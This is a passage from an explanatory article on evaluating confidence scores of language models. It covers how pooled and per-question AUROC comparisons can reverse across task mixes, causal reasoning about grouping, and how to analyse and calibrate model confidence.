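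The tokens of the final answer had an average AUROC of 0.633 on their own, and they were the best segment for four of the five models. Reasoning tends to push the probability of the answer close to 1 whichever answer it reaches, but small differences near 1 can still contain some information, and the logit gap reflects them better than the probability itself. Other tokens also contain some of the signal, since the AUROC stayed at 0.628 when Zhou and colleagues removed the answer from the last 1,000 tokens. The signal also grew during the summary that follows the reasoning, from 0.537 in its first quarter to 0.621 in its last. Position may not be the cause, because what the models write also changes along the way.

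Two independent studies found no information about single attempts near the start. Bulut tested the activation probe at ten points from the 4th token to the 512th, and its within-problem AUROC stayed between 0.48 and 0.53.

The two studies seem to disagree about difficulty. Bulut's probe soon became worse at telling problems apart, with its pooled AUROC falling from 0.849 at the fourth token to 0.586 at the 16th and staying near 0.55 from the 32nd. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the C-index rose from 0.578 for the first 100 tokens to 0.723 for the first 1,000. The most likely explanation is that the probe read only the four latest tokens at each point, while the logit gap was averaged over everything written so far. Information about the question can fade from the model's internal state while small differences in certainty add up. The studies also used different models, problems and measures.

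Bulut's direct test of early token statistics is much less conclusive. It used two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, on problems from MATH. The baseline classifier used only information available before the model starts writing, such as the problem's official difficulty level, topic and length, and which model would attempt it. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, including the average entropy and its trend, the average surprisal, the margin between the two most probable tokens and several properties of the activations.

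The added measurements raised the AUROC for predicting success from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut had fixed the method in advance and ran the final test once, which rules out picking a favourable result afterwards. But the test covered only 33 runs, so it could easily have missed a useful gain, and Bulut says the result doesn't show that the early signals are worthless. On a second outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch in 4,096 tokens, the added measurements lowered the AUROC by 0.090, again with an interval that includes zero.

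The test also left no room to improve the ranking for Gemma 4 E4B, because the baseline had already ranked all 16 test runs perfectly. For Ministral, the early measurements raised the baseline's score from 0.69 to 0.76, but 17 runs are far too few to support a claim either way.

On a few problems, the first tokens do carry some information about whether an individual attempt will be right. After the planned analyses, Bulut trained a separate activation probe for each of the 22 problems, so that no probe had to work on problems it hadn't seen. On average these probes were still at chance at the fourth token, but on three problems they reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In two of the three, the wrong attempts were much shorter than the right ones, with median lengths of 2,364 versus 15,321 characters in one and 1,299 versus 5,168 in the other. In those wrong attempts, the model had apparently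 skipped the reasoning and answered straight away, which was visible from the first words.

On the third problem, right and wrong attempts were equally long, so they seem to have differed in content from the start. This is the least certain of the three results. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes sometimes reached 0.76 by chance. Together the three problems account for 84 of 2,178 failures. On the hard problems, where most failures occurred, the opening did not predict which attempts would fail.

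A probe trained to work across problems, with each problem's average activation subtracted, detected a weaker general signal. Its score was at chance at the fourth token, reached 0.556 at the 32nd, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that.

### Hard for this model or hard in general

In these studies, a question is difficult if the model under test tends to get it wrong, which may not match its difficulty for others. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, compared several signals from one model with the share of other models that failed on the same problem. They used eight models and 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. The table gives average rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The last two columns include only problems the model itself got right.

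| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

Mean token entropy was by far the weakest of the four signals. The number of tokens in the solution gave a correlation about twice as high. Among problems that a model had solved, its token entropy was a very weak predictor of which ones the other models found hard, while the other three signals kept most of their predictive strength.

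The target is rough because it depends on only seven other models, and the models' overall failure rates correlated only moderately with human difficulty ratings (0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC). This roughness lowers every number in the table but doesn't explain why token entropy does so much worse than the other signals. Bao and colleagues tested the first two signals on four models and the last two on all eight, so the cleanest comparison is between length and token entropy.

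Entropy was also one of the weaker scores in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the logit gap ranked questions much better. The correlations in the table therefore show only how average entropy performs, and a score that uses the less likely tokens might do better. It would still be risky to treat a low average probability as a sign that a problem is hard for anyone else.

### Winning every task and losing the total

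The same split between groups and totals affects comparisons between scores. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence scores on UNO-Bench, a set of 3,730 questions about sounds, images and combinations of the two. None of the scores below uses token probabilities. Agreement is the share of six sampled answers that match the chosen one, and spread measures how far apart the six answers are when a separate model turns them into lists of numbers. These are the AUROCs for answers by MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model:

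| Score | Audio | Both, multiple choice | Both, open answer | Images | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.724 | 0.546 | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| Spread | 0.712 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.642 |

Agreement beats spread on all four sets, by 0.08 on average. When all the questions are pooled, spread is nominally ahead by 0.004, which is well within the noise. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to over 80% across the sets, so a score can do well in the pool if its typical level happens to be higher on the easy sets, which could explain why agreement's lead disappeared. Ghinassi and colleagues put the pooled results in an appendix for this reason and use the average as their summary.

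Pooling also hid agreement's failure on the audio questions. For answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreement had a pooled AUROC of 0.599, but its AUROC on those questions was 0.451, so audio answers that the model repeated were slightly more likely to be wrong.

A benchmark's pool is only one of many possible mixes of tasks, and a system in use may face a different one. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) searched through all possible mixes. They used 11,019 published answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an older base model, to MMLU, CoQA (questions about a story), GSM8K and TriviaQA. The publishers had calculated 35 uncertainty scores for each answer, which gives 595 pairs of scores. The researchers used half the data to choose the leading score and the most damaging mix for each pair, then checked those choices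 on the other half.

In the second half, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these (28%), some mix of the same four tasks put the losing score ahead. The pairs overlap, because each score appears in 34 of them, so the 28% doesn't estimate how common such reversals are elsewhere. Movahhedrad and colleagues also don't claim that any real system would receive these mixes.

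One of the reversals is between sequence probability and a method that uses a natural-language-inference (NLI) model to judge how far sampled answers contradict one another. Sequence probability did better by at least 0.014 on each of the four tasks, and by 0.080 when the tasks were mixed in equal shares. On a mix of half GSM8K and half TriviaQA, it did worse by 0.079 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.111).

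Answer length probably explains this result. GSM8K answers include the worked solution, so their sequence probabilities are far lower than those of short TriviaQA answers. The two tasks had almost the same error rates, 45% and 43%, so a low sequence probability mostly indicated that the question came from GSM8K.

Invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose the two tasks have the same error rate and equal shares, sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.80 on each, and every GSM8K answer scores below every TriviaQA answer. Half of all pairs come from a single task. A quarter compare a correct TriviaQA answer with a wrong GSM8K one, and sequence probability gets all of them right. The last quarter compare a correct GSM8K answer with a wrong TriviaQA one, and it gets all of them wrong. The AUROC for the mix is

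0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.65.

A rival with 0.75 on every kind of pair would lose each task by 0.05 and win the mix by 0.10.

The reversal at the extreme mix is solid, but the smallest change in the mix that would cause a reversal is less certain. Starting from equal shares, moving about 13% of the questions between tasks could put sequence probability behind by 0.01 in the first half of the data. In the second half, the same deficit required moving about 17%, and the exact mix from the first half left sequence probability ahead by 0.007.

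All 66 reversals showed up in mixes of just two tasks, but a reversal can require three. A score could rank answers perfectly within each of three tasks but, between tasks, only follow the order of the tasks. With equal error rates, it would get half of the pairs from different tasks right. Its AUROC would be 0.75 on an even mix of two tasks and 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.667, on an even mix of three. A rival score with an AUROC of 0.708 on every mix would lose on each task and on every mix of two tasks, but win on the even mix of three.

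### What removes the reversals

If the reversals occur because scores sit at different levels on different tasks, putting the scores on the same level should remove them. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among the scores for the same task in the first half of the data. This preserves the order within every task, so no within-task AUROC changes. In the second half, all 66 reversals disappeared.

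The mathematics leads one to expect this. If each score has the same distribution on every task, then

lead on the mix = Σ q_g e_g (1 − e_g) × lead_g / (e(1 − e)),

where q_g is the share of task g in the mix, e_g is the error rate on that task, lead_g is one score's AUROC advantage on it and e is the error rate of the whole mix. Every weight is positive, so a score that leads on all the tasks must lead on any mix of them. Real ranks only match approximately from one half of the data to the other, which is why the researchers still had to test it.

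Ranking within each task also erases real differences between tasks. If a model gets 90% of one task wrong and 10% of another, a good score should be lower on the first, but the correction removes that difference. It also can't settle comparisons in which each score is better on some of the tasks. After the correction, the winner still depended on the mix of tasks in 347 of the 595 pairs, down from 422.

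Many of the reversals also depend on what counts as a correct answer. In the published CoQA labels, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference exactly, including capitals and punctuation. A more lenient check changed 676 of the 2,000 CoQA labels and no more than 28 on any other task. Movahhedrad and colleagues found 62 reversals in the first half of the data. With the published labels, 55 of them held up in the second half at the same mixes. Only 13 also held up with both the lenient check and a third set of labels from AlignScore, which automatically measures whether two texts agree.

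The largest reversal in the first half disappeared when the labels changed. It was between mean token entropy and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a model's internal states are. On a mix of MMLU and CoQA, token entropy was behind by 0.123 with the published labels, but ahead by 0.216 with the lenient check and by 0.307 with AlignScore. The reversal between sequence probability and the NLI-based score remained after both changes, at −0.076 and −0.047. Its mix contains no questions from CoQA, the dataset with the worst labels.

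A small repeat with a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, supports part of this account. It covered 1,715 answers and seven scores, and in four of the 21 pairs one score won on all four tasks in the first half. One of the four reversed in the second half, where sequence probability lost by 0.037 to CCP, a score that also considers alternative tokens, on a mix of about half GSM8K and half TriviaQA, the same two tasks as before. Ranking within tasks only reduced the gap to 0.026, with an interval that includes zero. The correction worked completely on Stable LM, but it may not do so on other models.

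Results were more stable in image classification. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared four confidence scores, including the MSP, for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 1,000 photographs degraded in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and snow. When they grouped the 15 types of degradation into four families, the same score won in every family in 15 of 18 comparisons, and each of those winners stayed ahead on every possible mix of families in the held-out images. When they treated each type as a separate group, 14 comparisons had the same winner in every group. The winner stayed ahead on any mix in ten of these, while three remained undecided and one reversed by at least 0.05. Ranking within groups left these counts unchanged.

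## Which reading should guide a decision, and how should the data be analysed?

Whether to use the pooled or the per-question result depends on the decision and on why the data fall into groups. With the same data, the pooled result can be the better guide to one decision and the per-question result to another, so neither is right in general.

### What causes what

The standard treatment of this choice comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, uses an invented drug trial with 80 patients. Here are its numbers with two prompts in place of the drug and no drug:

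| | Right answers, group 1 | Right answers, group 2 | Right answers, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Old prompt | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose the groups are easy and hard questions, and the developer happened to use the new prompt mostly on easy ones. Difficulty then affects both the choice of prompt and the chance of a right answer, so the developer should compare the prompts within each group. On an even mix of easy and hard questions, the new prompt would get 40% right and the old one 50%, so the developer should keep the old prompt.

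Now suppose the developer assigned the prompts at random, and the groups are short and long replies. The new prompt affects accuracy partly by making replies shorter. Comparing only replies of similar length would remove that part of its effect, so the developer should go by the totals and switch to the new prompt. Pearl's equivalent example is a drug that changes patients' blood pressure. The table has the same numbers in both cases, so the developer could not determine which prompt to use from any statistical test on those numbers.

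Pearl explains the sense of paradox with a theorem. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. Choosing a prompt can't change how many questions are hard, so a prompt that is worse on both easy and hard questions can't be better overall. If the replies are grouped by length instead, the theorem doesn't apply when the choice of prompt changes how many are short.

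The general rule, called the back-door criterion, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Grouping by a third variable gives the right answer if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and the grouping blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. In some cases neither table is right, because an unmeasured cause still biases the comparison.

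Grouping can also create a relation that wasn't there. Two coin tosses are independent, but if someone reports that at least one came up tails, a head on the first coin means a tail on the second. The same can happen when an analyst looks only at the questions a system answered. If the system answers when the logprob is high or when a search has found a relevant page, then the search found a relevant page for every low-logprob answer, and a low logprob may look like a sign of a correct answer. Controlling for more variables is therefore not always safer. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which smoking goes with higher grades overall, with lower grades within each age group, and with higher grades again within groups of the same age and parental income.

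The discussion so far concerns the effects of actions. A system that reads a logprob is only predicting, and a pooled relation can be useful for prediction even if it has no causal meaning. In the drug trial, a treated patient of unknown sex has a better than average chance of recovery, because most treated patients are men and men recover more often. In the earlier example, high-confidence answers were right 45% of the time and low-confidence ones 75%. A system that can't tell hard questions from easy ones should therefore trust the low-confidence answers more, as long as the mix of questions stays the same. If it can tell them apart, it should use the separate figures for hard and easy questions, because high-confidence answers are right more often within each set.

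*Comment*, a published reply in the debate over the paradox, agrees with another contributor, Armistead, that the central issues can be handled without causality, though it accepts causality as a useful tool for choosing what to group by. That is reasonable for prediction, but I can't see how a developer could choose between the two prompts without knowing whether the prompt changed the groups.

### Matching the result to the use

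A system that sends hard questions to a stronger model needs a score that predicts which questions the small model will get wrong. A between-question AUROC or a C-index measures how well the score does this. The score doesn't also need to pick the best of ten attempts at the same question. The developer should still check accuracy after routing, since sending a question that both models get wrong costs money without improving accuracy.

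Choosing among several answers to one question requires scores that separate the right answers to that question from the wrong ones. Even that doesn't guarantee a better choice, because the result also depends on how the system uses the scores. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five responses, four of which share the same wrong answer. If the right response scores 2 and the wrong ones score 1 each, the ranking is perfect, but adding up the scores for each answer gives the wrong answer 4 and the right answer 2.

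The opposite rule, picking the single highest-scoring response, would succeed in that example but does badly in practice when the scores are only slightly informative. With 256 responses per question, Zhou and colleagues measured 73.9% accuracy for picking the response with the highest self-certainty, 78.7% for a plain majority vote, and 79.6% for a vote weighted by self-certainty.

A developer who sets one abstention threshold for mixed traffic is comparing answers across questions and topics, and so needs pooled results on the mix that the system will receive. Movahhedrad and colleagues likewise say that an average of per-task AUROCs suits a score that ranks answers only within each task, while a pooled AUROC suits a score that has to rank answers from different tasks together.

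Using a threshold also requires confidence to be calibrated within each group. Otherwise the system may lose points on one topic even though its confidence matches its accuracy on average, as with the chemistry questions in the earlier example.

A calibrated probability also may not settle what to do next. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, consider a model that predicts how viewers feel about a Van Gogh painting and gives contentment and sadness 50% each. That prediction is calibrated whether half the viewers feel content and half feel sad, or every viewer is torn between the two. In the first case, it helps to find out which kind of viewer is asking, and if each group is certain, knowing a viewer's group would lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0. In the second case, there are no groups to distinguish, and viewers may need more evidence.

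Claims about a model's internal process need the most evidence. An example is the claim in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence affects what it does. If a model abstains more often when its confidence is low, hard questions may be causing both. Comparing attempts at the same question removes that explanation, but the attempts still differ in what the model wrote. The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that changes the model's confidence while keeping the question the same.

 

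That 2026 paper measures stated confidence by showing a model a question, four options and its own earlier answer, and asking it to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A link between these ratings and later abstentions would not be enough to show that one causes the other, because the question could still explain both. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues isolated one influence by moving an answer from the assistant's part of the conversation to the user's without changing the question or the answer.

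### Early scores for sampling, late scores for voting

Zhou and colleagues built a method that uses the logit gap for two purposes, each at the point in a response where the gap is most informative. Early in a response, the gap helps to show how hard the question is, so the method uses it to decide how many responses to generate. Near the end, the gap gives a little information about whether that response is right, so the method uses it to weight the votes.

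The system generates complete responses until 32 have an average logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens that exceeds a threshold, or until it has generated 256 in total. The researchers set the threshold for each model using a separate mathematics competition. The system then ranks all the responses that contain a valid answer by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest-ranked response gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on, and the system chooses the answer with the most votes.

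These are the average accuracies over five models and three question sets:

| Number of responses | Majority vote | Vote weighted by late logit gap | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early logit gap | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

The full method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The early rule produced the entire saving but slightly lowered accuracy. The weighted vote raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points with the smaller samples. Weighting by the logit gap of the whole response would have raised it by 0.69 points, so using only the end of the response added 0.41.

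Much of the saving didn't need a confidence score. A majority vote over a fixed 32 responses reached 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens. The early rule scored 0.17 points higher but used about 40% more tokens than that vote. The median number of responses was 32 for every model, so on most questions the rule stopped as soon as it could. Comparing the full method with a weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses would show how much the early rule adds, but that comparison is missing.

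The gain from weighted voting was largest on Gemma 4 E4B (2.58 points) and Qwen3-8B (1.37 points), the two models whose late logit gaps best separated right from wrong answers to the same question. On Gemma 4 26B, where that separation was weakest, the gain was −0.01 points. This pattern is consistent with weighted voting helping through within-question information, but only five models were tested.

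The overall gain of 0.83 points is also small given how few questions there are. Each question set counts equally and the two AIME sets have only 30 questions each, so the overall average rises by 0.22 points if one model goes from always wrong to always right on one AIME question. Four such changes, out of 300 pairs of a model and an AIME question, would account for the whole gain. The experiment was a simulation that drew on 1,024 stored responses per question, which makes the sampling noise small but doesn't add any questions.

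### An order of work

To find out what a confidence score is good for, an analyst should plot individual questions before averaging across them. One plot can show each question as a point, with its average score on one axis and its share of right answers on the other, coloured by task. This shows whether one task differs from the rest and whether a few extreme questions dominate the average. A second plot can give each question a row, with its right and wrong attempts placed by score, to show whether the score separates them.

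A within-question AUROC requires at least one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Getting both usually takes several attempts, and more than a handful if the model is good. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, four attempts include both a right and a wrong answer only 34% of the time. With 16 attempts, that rises to 81%.

The analyst also needs a baseline that uses only features of the question, such as its length, topic and official difficulty. Bulut points out that no score based only on the question can rank single attempts at different questions better than the model's true success rate on each question. That rate is therefore the upper limit for a difficulty measure, although nobody knows it in advance for a new question.

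*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates these precautions. It tests whether a probe on a model's internal states can predict if an answer will be correct before the answer appears. On GSM8K, the researchers sampled four solutions to each of 170 questions. They kept all the solutions to a question on the same side of the train/test split. Their baseline included the lengths of the question and the partial solution, the mean token logprob and the entropy. The probe improved on this baseline by 0.066.

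The same study shows why a gain needs checking on new questions. On a set of logic problems, a probe that read only the prompt beat a baseline of prompt length and proof depth by 0.097 on 510 questions (95% interval −0.006 to 0.199). On 599 new questions, it was 0.038 worse than the baseline (interval for the difference −0.111 to 0.038).

Margins of error should come from resampling whole questions. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every answer to each question drawn, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling single answers would treat ten attempts at one question as independent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each with 70% accuracy, and the correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.5. The 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182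 independent ones, so the standard error of the accuracy is 3.4 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 found by treating all the answers as independent.

The report should give the result for each group and the number of right and wrong answers in that group. It should also give results for other mixes of the groups, because one score can outperform another on every task and still do worse on some mix. The analyst should set the range of plausible mixes before seeing the results. Movahhedrad and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient range afterwards changes the claim.

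Trying a grid of mixes is not quite enough, because a reversal could lie between two grid points. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove a correction for this. If the shares move in steps of 1/m, the smallest lead on the grid is g and the largest lead within any single group is b, then the lead on every possible mix is at least

(m × g − b) / (m − 1).

With steps of 5% (m = 20), a smallest grid lead of 0.01 and a largest group lead of 0.08, the bound is 0.006, so no mix can reverse the result. If the smallest grid lead is 0.003 instead, the bound is −0.001, and some mix might reverse the result. These bounds apply only to the answers in the dataset, so a claim about new answers also needs margins of error.

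### Item effects and changing coefficients

The simplest way to isolate the within-question relation is to subtract each question's average score from the scores of its answers. A logistic regression can estimate both relations together. If s is an answer's score, m is the average score for its question and p is the chance that the answer is right, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + B × m + W × (s − m).

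The coefficient B describes how success changes between questions with different average scores, and W describes how it changes between answers to the same question. A regression on s alone forces B and W to be equal. Another option is to replace a and B × m with a separate constant for each question, called an item effect, which accounts for everything the answers to that question share.

A coefficient can change when the analyst adds item effects even if nothing was confounded. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy, and half the answers in each set have a high score. These numbers are invented:

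| | Right with a low score | Right with a high score | Odds ratio | Logistic coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 10% | 50% | 9 | 2.20 |
| Easy questions | 50% | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| All questions | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 1.69 |

The coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. High scores are equally common in both sets, so difficulty can't confound the comparison. A high score adds 40 percentage points to the chance of being right, both within each set and overall. Yet the coefficient rises from 1.69 to 2.20 when the regression accounts for difficulty.

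Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. It happens because odds are not proportional to probabilities, so the odds of an average probability differ from the average of the odds. The two coefficients measure different things, so a rise in the coefficient does not by itself show that difficulty had been hiding part of the relation. Non-collapsibility alone can change the size of the coefficient but not its sign. Reporting the difference in predicted probabilities next to the coefficient avoids most of the confusion.

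Item effects also need enough answers per question. With only two, ordinary logistic regression with a constant for each question gives a coefficient that tends towards twice its true value. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by modelling only which of a question's answers were right.

Results for single questions are noisier still. If a question has five right and five wrong answers and the confidence score is unrelated to correctness, its AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.19. Among 100 such questions, one or two would have an AUROC above 0.9 by chance, and about as many would fall below 0.1. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard deviation falls to 0.06. Without some adjustment for this noise, a list of questions on which confidence appears to work will consist mostly of chance results. A multilevel model helps by pulling each question's estimate towards the overall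 average, more strongly where there are fewer answers.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

The same division applies when a model receives more information about one problem. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie study a model's confidence before it answers. They give the model the same problem with different subsets of the evidence, and call each combination an evidence state. For each state, p is how often the model answers correctly from it, and c is the model's confidence.

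They prove that the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (c − p)² = average of (mean c − mean p)² + average within-problem variance of (c − p),

where the means are taken over the states of one problem, and problems with more states count for more. The first part is the error in how hard the problem is on average. The other part is zero only if confidence rises and falls by exactly as much as success does when the evidence changes.

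Suppose a model gets a diagnosis right 20% of the time from the patient's history alone and 80% of the time when a test result is added, and its confidence is 0.5 in both states. The mean confidence equals the mean success rate, so the first part is 0. But the errors in the two states are +0.3 and −0.3, so the within-problem part is 0.09. Answers given at 0.5 confidence are right half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order the test.

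To reduce both parts, the researchers train the model's token probabilities directly, using a method they call SuffiCE. The model is prompted to judge whether it has sufficient information, and replies A to answer or S to seek more. Its confidence is the probability of A, after the probabilities of A and S are rescaled to sum to one. For each evidence state, the researchers sample ten answers from a frozen copy of the model and train the confidence to match the share that are correct.

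They tested it on two sets of medical cases and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from three different paragraphs. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue. The change correlation compares changes in confidence with changes in success when the model gets more evidence about the same problem.

| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained probability of A | 0.197 | 0.752 | 0.356 |
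| Rescaled to fit success rates | 0.099 | 0.752 | 0.389 |
| Trained on complete evidence only | 0.101 | 0.794 | 0.532 |
| SuffiCE | 0.078 | 0.828 | 0.666 |

Rescaling halved the Brier score but did not improve the ranking. Training on complete evidence, for the same number of steps as SuffiCE, taught the model more about which problems were hard, but the model's confidence followed the evidence less closely than it did after training on many evidence states.

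Some MuSiQue questions form a chain, in which each fact is needed to look up the next. With the first two paragraphs of a chain, confidence before training averaged 0.71, although the model was right only 6% of the time. After training, confidence was 0.16, and it rose when the last paragraph was added. In one medical case, a newborn with a blocked bowel, the success rate was 20% from the history alone, 40% with an X-ray and 100% once a biopsy was added. SuffiCE's confidence was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. It rose sharply with the biopsy, the decisive test, but was far too high for the history alone.

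The training doesn't carry over fully to other data. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam cases and tested it on real emergency admissions, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746, but the Brier score got worse, from 0.124 to 0.167. A developer with a new kind of case would have to recalibrate. The researchers also prepared the evidence states in advance, so the method hasn't yet been tested in a live conversation where the model chooses what to ask for.

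In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how often a different model, Kimi K2.6, would be right. The Qwen model was never given Kimi's answers, but its predictions matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimate on Brier score in all three datasets. Predicting a model's success well, even as the evidence changes, therefore doesn't require access to that model's internal states.
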